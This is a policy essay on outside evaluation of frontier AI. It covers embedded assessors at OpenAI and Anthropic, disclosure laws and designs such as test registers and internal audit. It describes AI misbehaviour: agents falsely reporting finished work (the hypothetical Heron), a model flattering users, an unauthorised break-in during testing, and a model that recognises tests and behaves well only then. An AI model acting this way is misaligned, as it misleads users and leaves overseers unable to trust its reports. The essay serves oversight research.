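- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine training, evaluations and use inside the company.
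- METR will search for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will examine the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

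Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire plans to publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's help is just as useful under such an arrangement, but it is a weaker check on OpenAI than the other three.

The terms for the other assessors and the government institutes compare as follows:

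| Evaluator | Access | Who pays | Right to publish | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | No fee from Anthropic, which lets METR use its models free | Own reports, subject to redactions | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff for four months | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Two reports, subject to redactions | None |
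| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one training run | AI companies let METR use their models free | Own reports, subject to redactions and requests for delay | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and evaluations for six weeks | No fee; OpenAI supplies computing power | Own report, with nothing on internal-only models | None, but a board committee gets the full report |
| UK and US government institutes | Whatever each developer agrees to | Governments | Own reports, within the terms agreed | None |

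Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions, and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

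Under the agreement, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Such a model may be more capable than any model on sale, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. The public wouldn't learn of a serious fault in an internal model, although the board committee would.

Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

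OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them. It included this in the seven principles for outside assessments that it listed in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay makes sense for a security hole, which criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it, but less sense for a model that misreports its own work, because its users could protect themselves if they knew.

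NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved.

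A short pilot is a reasonable way to start when outsiders will handle valuable secrets. But talking to staff is especially important for finding test results that an organisation has discounted. For example, an assessor who saw only the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, would have missed the testers' doubts about it.

METR and Transluce take no fee for this kind of work, so unlike Gujarat's auditors, they don't risk losing a paying client. But both still depend on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes a report could legally decline to invite the evaluators back.

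Google and Meta took part in an earlier pilot with Anthropic and OpenAI. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that each company let it test the company's most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR says that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, they held back nothing important to its conclusions.

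### What the government institutes can see

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models by agreement with developers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that surveyed AI companies, that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model and final release candidates. It named AISI and CAISI among the organisations it had worked with.

AISI has shown that an institute with voluntary access can publish an unwelcome result. It tested GPT-6 Astra with the blocking classifiers switched off, which an ordinary customer could not do, and published its own account of the model's unauthorised attacks 25 days after the model's release. Taxpayers fund AISI, so it doesn't need a developer's money, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and no British law makes a company wait for its findings. DOT&E is stronger in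 this respect, because the Pentagon must wait for its report before full-rate production.

### What must a company disclose?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all cover the largest developers. They treat bad results differently:

| Law | In force | Unfavourable results | Models used only inside the company | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Published summary with each new model, for catastrophic risks | Summaries go to a state office | Banned, with an exception for good faith |
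| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Banned |
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Reported to the EU's AI Office under the code of practice | Mostly outside the law | Fines for misleading the regulator |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, so violating their own framework can be illegal. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

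The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many damaging findings are much less serious. GPT-4o's flattery would not have qualified, and GPT-6.2 Astra's failure to report obstacles to its work probably wouldn't either.

The developer also writes its own summary. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but allows statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Newport's staff, who believed their depth recorder, would have had a good defence under such a rule. Wehr would have had a much weaker one if he had told his superiors that the torpedoes' depth-keeping was sound. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold.

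The larger developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used only inside the company, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. A state official may therefore know about a danger that Transluce has agreed not to publish. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

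New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It will require companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

The EU's law relies more on regulators than on publication. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. One way to meet these duties is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which asks signatories to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and evaluation results before putting the model on the market. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The public may get only a summary, and only if one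 is needed to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

The EU's law gives the Commission much more power than any embedded assessor has. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the law mainly concerns models on the European market. Most of its duties don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, although the code asks signatories to assess risks while developing a model they plan to sell.

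### Protection for staff

An employee may be the only person who can tell outsiders that managers have discounted a result. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The larger developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

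This would help someone like the members of the Ajax safety team, who took their concerns outside the chain of command, but not an employee who told a journalist. It also does not clearly cover someone who thinks managers gave a bad result too little weight, unless the danger is catastrophic or the company has broken the law. Embedded assessors probably fall outside it too, because they work for METR, Apollo or Transluce rather than the developer.

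The RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection of its own, but New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It is broader than California's law because it also protects contractors and their staff, but it still applies only to people who report a breach.

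### The evaluators on their own limits

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have been testing models too late. They often received only the finished version, shortly before release. According to the paper, such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for a long time before selling it, and many risks depend on how the company monitors the model as well as on the model itself.

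Evaluators may have access to the evidence without anyone else seeing it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), another personal essay, argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an auditor to verify. It calls for evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Those scientists could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will prevent complete openness.

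Her essay appeared on 25 September. Less than six weeks later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic with most of the best evidence missing. METR's staff had been able to examine that evidence, which no outsider could do when OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators see only finished models. But other scientists still had to trust METR's judgement.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce partly addresses this. The board committee will receive the complete findings, but the published terms don't require it to respond.

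## Which institutional designs would make bad AI results harder to discount?

An outside evaluator who reads a company's private results still can't make anyone act on them. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed designs that would each strengthen mainly one link in the chain from a test to a warning:

| Link | Designs |
|---|---|
| Testing | A second measurement by a different method; evaluators paid from a common fund |
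| Recording | A register of tests, filled in before they run |
| Reporting | Internal audit; a channel for staff and users |
| Deciding | Release thresholds fixed in advance; a named official who accepts known faults; a regulator that can stop a release |
| Warning users | Publication without the developer's consent |

AI developers have tried few of these designs, so most of the evidence comes from other industries. Some of their proponents also stand to gain from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a detailed case for outside audits of AI companies, and several of Brundage, Dreksler and the colleagues who wrote it work for groups such as METR and Apollo Research that could expect to carry out the audits.

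### Measuring twice, in different ways

A second test method can catch the kind of shared error that occurred at Newport. Suppose a company tests an AI agent on office tasks and has another model grade the agent's summaries of its work. An agent that writes convincing but false summaries will get good grades every time. A second team could ignore the summaries and inspect the files the agent should have changed.

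The torpedo nets are the clearest evidence for testing with a second method. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute used a simulation to find a tendency in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own test had missed.

Outsiders know less about the system than its developers do, and they may mistake a fault in their own set-up for a fault in the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties that METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, had when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

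Outsiders can make up for much of this with more time and better access. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. A developer's engineers can also explain the system and correct factual errors, as long as the outsiders choose the method. Familiarity with a system doesn't guarantee good testing either, since Newport's engineers knew the Mark 14 better than anyone and still tested it poorly.

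In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck of Redwood Research objects that Brundage and colleagues, among others, conflate producing facts with analysing evidence, which needs different skills. He expects that outsiders should produce only a small share of the facts and that the company should report the rest. If he is right, the best use of a second measurement is to check the few results that could change a release decision.

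Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. A large developer could easily afford that, but a start-up might not be able to.

### Evaluators whom the developer doesn't pick

An evaluator who fears losing a client may choose an easy test. To prevent this, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal requirement that AI companies pay fees into a common fund. An administrator, independent of both the companies and the evaluators, would choose a qualified evaluator for each job and pay it. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators could not sell a company advice on fixing the faults they found.

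Gujarat's pollution auditors became far more truthful under similar rules. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the opposite arrangement, in which banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Companies can pay for scrutiny without choosing who does it. Since 1992, for example, fees from American drug companies have helped to fund the government's review of their medicines.

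Brundage and colleagues agree that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, but they don't recommend a specific alternative because the evidence is limited. They think insurers might be well suited to pay auditors, since an insurer loses money if an audit understates a risk. Leading developers have asked for much less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes its members' practices in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The report supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and lets developers choose its timing and depth.

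Recent American laws fall between these positions. An Illinois law passed in 2026 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must be financially independent, but the developer still hires the auditor, a feature of the old Gujarat system that the experiment removed. California has set up certification for independent verifiers but doesn't require any company to use one. Anthropic has voluntarily gone a little further. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer.

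Evaluators paid from a common fund would no longer fear losing a fee, but they could still fear losing access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need a developer's cooperation to see its next model may feel pressure to soften their conclusions. Some evaluators have rules to protect their independence. SecureBio, for example, which assesses biological risks, never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it keeps control of the analysis and the write-up. Such rules protect a report from interference, but a company can still refuse to work with a critical evaluator again.

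To make bad results harder to discount, evaluators need a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator settle disputes over access, with decisions that bind both sides. If information were still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

A verdict of "insufficient evidence" helps with a dilemma that Buck describes. If evaluators make their best guess when a company withholds information, a company with something bad to hide gains by withholding it, much as in Dye's model of disclosure. But if evaluators assume the worst, people who know the company may stop believing them. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers, scored Google poorly on security because it had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. A verdict of "insufficient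 evidence" is accurate whatever the company is hiding, and a release rule can still treat it as a failure.

Researchers also disagree about embedded assessors. Charnock and colleagues want developers to host them continuously, while Kalkar and colleagues see them as an early sign that industry is capturing its evaluators, because the company sets the terms. Kalkar and colleagues are right about who sets the terms, but working inside a company does not necessarily lead to capture. Inspectors also work on site in banks and nuclear plants, under laws that give them the right to be there. With the same access, an AI assessor would have much more freedom if the company could not remove her.

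### A register of tests

A developer can also mislead people by running many tests and reporting only the best result. Suppose an agent falsely reports finishing a task in 6% of cases, and the developer wants to show that the rate is no more than 3%. A single test of 100 tasks has a 14% chance of producing that result. If the developer writes five versions of the test, the chance that at least one produces it rises to 54%, assuming the results are independent.

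A test register would make bad results harder to discount. Before each test, the developer would record the model version, the tasks, the scoring method and the result that would count as a failure. The developer would have to enter the outcome by a fixed date, even if it abandoned the test. It could change the plan, but the register would show when and why.

Scientists already preregister their methods, and the practice works for AI. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 existing models, registered its full method on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models that came out later, so nobody could have adjusted the method to suit them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to name the results that would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say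 whether they registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Private registration matters because a developer could otherwise train a model on the published tasks.

One objection to registering tests is the paperwork. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists generally recommended registration, although it could make projects longer and more stressful. AI developers also test models throughout training, and some of the most useful discoveries come from people trying whatever occurs to them. A company could therefore limit the register to tests it might later use to justify a release. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report unplanned findings under a separate heading.

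A company could still run a test in private and register it only if the model passed. To catch that, an auditor could compare the register with a random sample of the company's computer logs.

### Getting bad news to the board

In many companies, an internal audit team checks whether managers are handling risks properly, and it reports to the board of directors instead of to those managers. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should have such a team too. He uses the three lines model, a common scheme he had applied to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In this model, the people who build a product are responsible for its risks, specialists in areas such as security and compliance support and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both groups.

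The board needs its own source of information because most of its members work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. The German Torpedo Inspectorate had the same weakness, since it learned about torpedoes from the institute it was supervising. Schuett notes that the engineers who develop an AI model often evaluate it as well, and may unintentionally play down a worrying result. An internal auditor could sit in on their discussions of the result and question a convenient interpretation.

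Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud. These studies are only moderately good evidence, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. When he wrote, no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit team.

Managers can capture internal auditors, who work in the same building and may want a promotion. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too weak to provide credible assurance by itself. Schuett also wants external auditors, so they disagree less than they seem to. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine a compromise in which a chief auditor on staff brings in outside specialists. That can make capture harder, especially if the board controls the chief auditor's pay.

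Internal audit can also slow a company down. Gomez and colleagues point out that major models come out about every 110 days, and that auditing the models delays releases more than auditing the company's decision-making. Internal auditors would therefore do better to check how managers treat bad results than to repeat the evaluations.

Staff and users also need a way to report problems without going through the development team. Schuett suggests that employees could take their concerns to internal audit, which could pass them to the board without making secrets public. Anthropic has an anonymous channel, but AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that it covers only suspected breaches of the company's scaling policy. An employee who thought managers had explained away a reliability test might have no breach to report. The channel also doesn't bypass management, because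 reports go to the officer in charge of the policy, and reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president.

A popular product attracts complaints about everything, so the team that receives them will get many false alarms. It can filter the complaints by comparing how often users report a particular problem with the new model and with the old one. Silence among staff is harder to deal with. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, but cite evidence that some tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management.

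### Thresholds and the burden of proof

A manager who sees a bad score before deciding what counts as bad can usually find a reason to accept it. Setting the release threshold before the test removes that freedom. The burden of proof also matters. If critics have to prove that a model is unreliable, 200 conversations without a failure may look reassuring, but a developer that has to show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 conversations without one, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05.

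A commitment to act on bad results can discourage a company from acknowledging them. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy of pausing development and release if a model became too dangerous for its existing safeguards. GovAI reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment partly because reaching a threshold could be so costly that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. GovAI's writers disliked the change at first, but decided that admitting this problem was better than retaining a promise the company would not keep.

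A stricter rule could also lead developers to test less. Suppose a test costs c and has a probability q of revealing a fault. If nobody finds the fault before release, it later costs the developer L. If the test finds it, the developer must delay the release, which costs D. A voluntary test is worth running only if

q(L − D) > c

With q at 20%, L at 30, D at 10 and c at 2, the left side is 4, so the developer tests. If a rule meant to give bad results more weight requires a longer delay and raises D to 25, the left side falls to 1, below c. The developer is then better off not testing, so fewer bad results are found.

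The remedy is to also penalise developers for skipping the test. If releasing an untested model carries a penalty N, for example because the release breaks the law or voids the developer's insurance, then testing is worthwhile when q(L − D) + N > c. In this example, N only has to be greater than 1. Requiring a test before every release creates such a penalty. It won't make developers look for faults the required test doesn't cover, so outside evaluators and staff still need ways to report them.

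The people who would lose out if a model crossed a threshold also shouldn't decide whether it has. Smaller consequences for narrow failures would further reduce the temptation to discount a bad result. A model that narrowly fails could lose one feature or go to fewer customers, so the whole launch wouldn't depend on a point or two. Homewood and colleagues are cautious on this question. They discuss holding back some activities until a company fully complies with its safety framework, but even their "comprehensive" option requires compliance only in key areas.

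### A signature under a known fault

Sometimes the right decision is to release a flawed model. A company could then require a named official to accept the flaw in writing, so that there is a record of who made the decision. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing the assessors' findings and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt.

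There is little direct evidence for requiring managers to sign when they accept a risk. Brundage and colleagues mention research suggesting that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings, but an auditor who signs an opinion is not in quite the same position as a manager who accepts a risk. The Ajax armoured vehicle gives a reason for doubt, because the minister received a signed letter saying it was safe when it was not.

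The official should have to sign an admission of the fault, rather than an assurance like that letter. "Falsely reports success in one long task out of 17" is much harder to sign casually than "safe to operate". The acceptance should also expire on a fixed date, so that the fault doesn't come to seem normal, as O-ring damage did at NASA. The official might still be blamed for decisions that others forced on him, so the board should receive a copy of the admission before the release.

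### A regulator that can say no

All the designs so far let the company make the final decision. The European Commission can already order a model off the European market, but no American regulator has a general power to stop an AI model's release. The US government does have that power over new medicines, which it gained only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two fatal crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

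The same researchers doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they prefer private audits under public supervision. But a regulator could rule on evidence from the company and an independent evaluator instead of running every test itself. It would step in only when a model had failed a threshold or a required test was missing, and it would have to rule within a fixed number of days.

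The power would also have to cover ordinary failures. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe about as large as those covered by California's law. An agent that regularly lies about finishing its work could cause a lot of harm without meeting that standard.

A serious objection from careful developers is that delay helps their less careful rivals. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for dropping its commitment to pause. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Brundage and colleagues accept part of this argument. If only some companies undergo audits, the responsible ones pay for them and the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

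The argument is strongest against voluntary promises. A rule for every model on a market, including foreign ones, doesn't disadvantage careful companies there and may help them, since they are more likely to pass the first time. The delays may also be short. Four weeks is about a quarter of the usual gap between major models, and OpenAI survived losing GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. But a national regulator can't slow a foreign company that sells elsewhere or uses its best models internally. If a rival is only weeks behind and much less careful, a long delay could do more harm than good. That is a reason to limit long delays to serious faults, but not to let each developer decide whether its rivals are dangerous enough to exempt it from a delay.

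### Publishing without permission

If a company releases a flawed model anyway, users can still protect themselves if they are told about the flaws. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every evaluation end with a public statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. The company and the body that oversees evaluators would get the full report. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from them, but not findings that were merely embarrassing.

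Researchers who have no agreement with a developer are in a weaker position. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models for faults can lose their access or face legal threats. A safe harbour, a legal guarantee that a company can't punish honest testing, would let them publish too.

Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone who found a weakness during a security review later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. But these risks come mostly from giving outsiders access, and companies can limit them with background checks, monitored computers and locked rooms. Publishing a failure rate reveals very little that a thief could use. The evaluator would have to delay publication only for a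 security hole, and only for a fixed period while the company repaired it.

### Two weeks before launch

Suppose a company plans to release a new AI agent, Heron, in two weeks. Managers have set a 3% limit on false claims of success, and customers will give Heron a million long tasks a day. In the final reliability test, Heron falsely claims to have finished 24 of 400 tasks, or 6%. The previous model's rate was 2%. If Heron's true rate were 3%, a result this bad would occur about once in 800 tests.

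With no safeguards, the development team suspects the automatic grader, rereads the 24 failures and correctly finds that the grader was wrong about 13 of them. The remaining 11 are 2.75% of the total, so the team reports a pass, and the managers never hear about the original 6%. Nobody rereads the 376 successes, where the grader has missed another 13 false claims. Heron launches on time and makes 60,000 false claims a day, 40,000 more than the old model would have. Customers notice, but each assumes their own instructions are at fault. The company takes six weeks to see the pattern, and by then, without anyone having lied, Heron has made almost 1.7 million extra false claims.

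This version of the case adds only outside testers, who receive Heron ten days before launch, know nothing about the internal test and have time for only 100 tasks. They find three false claims. An agent with a true rate of 6% would make three or fewer about one time in seven, so the testers are unlucky, but the result is plausible. Their draft says that the result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The company's announcement says that independent experts found a rate of 3%. The testers keep working on the released model and publish a larger test three weeks after launch. Customers then start to check Heron's work, which avoids perhaps half of the damage. The testers helped, but they couldn't challenge the internal test result because they had never seen it.

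Combining these designs changes what happens on the first day. The company has registered the test, so the 24 failures are on record before anyone can argue about them. The team may still challenge the grader, but the registered plan requires people who don't know the original scores to reread all 400 cases. They remove 13 failures and add 13 others, so the total stays at 24. Meanwhile, an evaluator assigned by the common fund gives Heron 300 new tasks and inspects the files. Heron makes 17 false claims, or 5.7%.

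Internal audit sends both results to the board, along with the team's objections. The product chief could still release Heron for all tasks, but she would have to sign a notice telling customers that it falsely reports success in about one in 17 long tasks. She decides to launch Heron on time for short questions and keep the old model for long tasks.

The engineers need five weeks to repair the fault. The company's registered burden of proof allows Heron at most 6 false claims in 400 new tasks, because an agent with a true rate of 3% would do that well only about 4% of the time. The 11 failures that satisfied the team in the first version would have been too many. Heron makes 5, and the full release goes ahead. The delay has cost the company sales and made customers wait for a better agent, and a competitor may have won some of them over in the meantime.

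The same arrangements would have helped if the first result had been a false alarm. If the rereading had left only four false claims and the file inspection had found another three in 300, the company could have launched on schedule with two measurements to show doubtful customers.

They would not have helped much if Heron could recognise tests. It might then have behaved well for both the grader and the file inspectors, and gone back to making false claims at work. Customers would have been the first to notice, so the company would have needed someone outside the development team to read their complaints from launch day.
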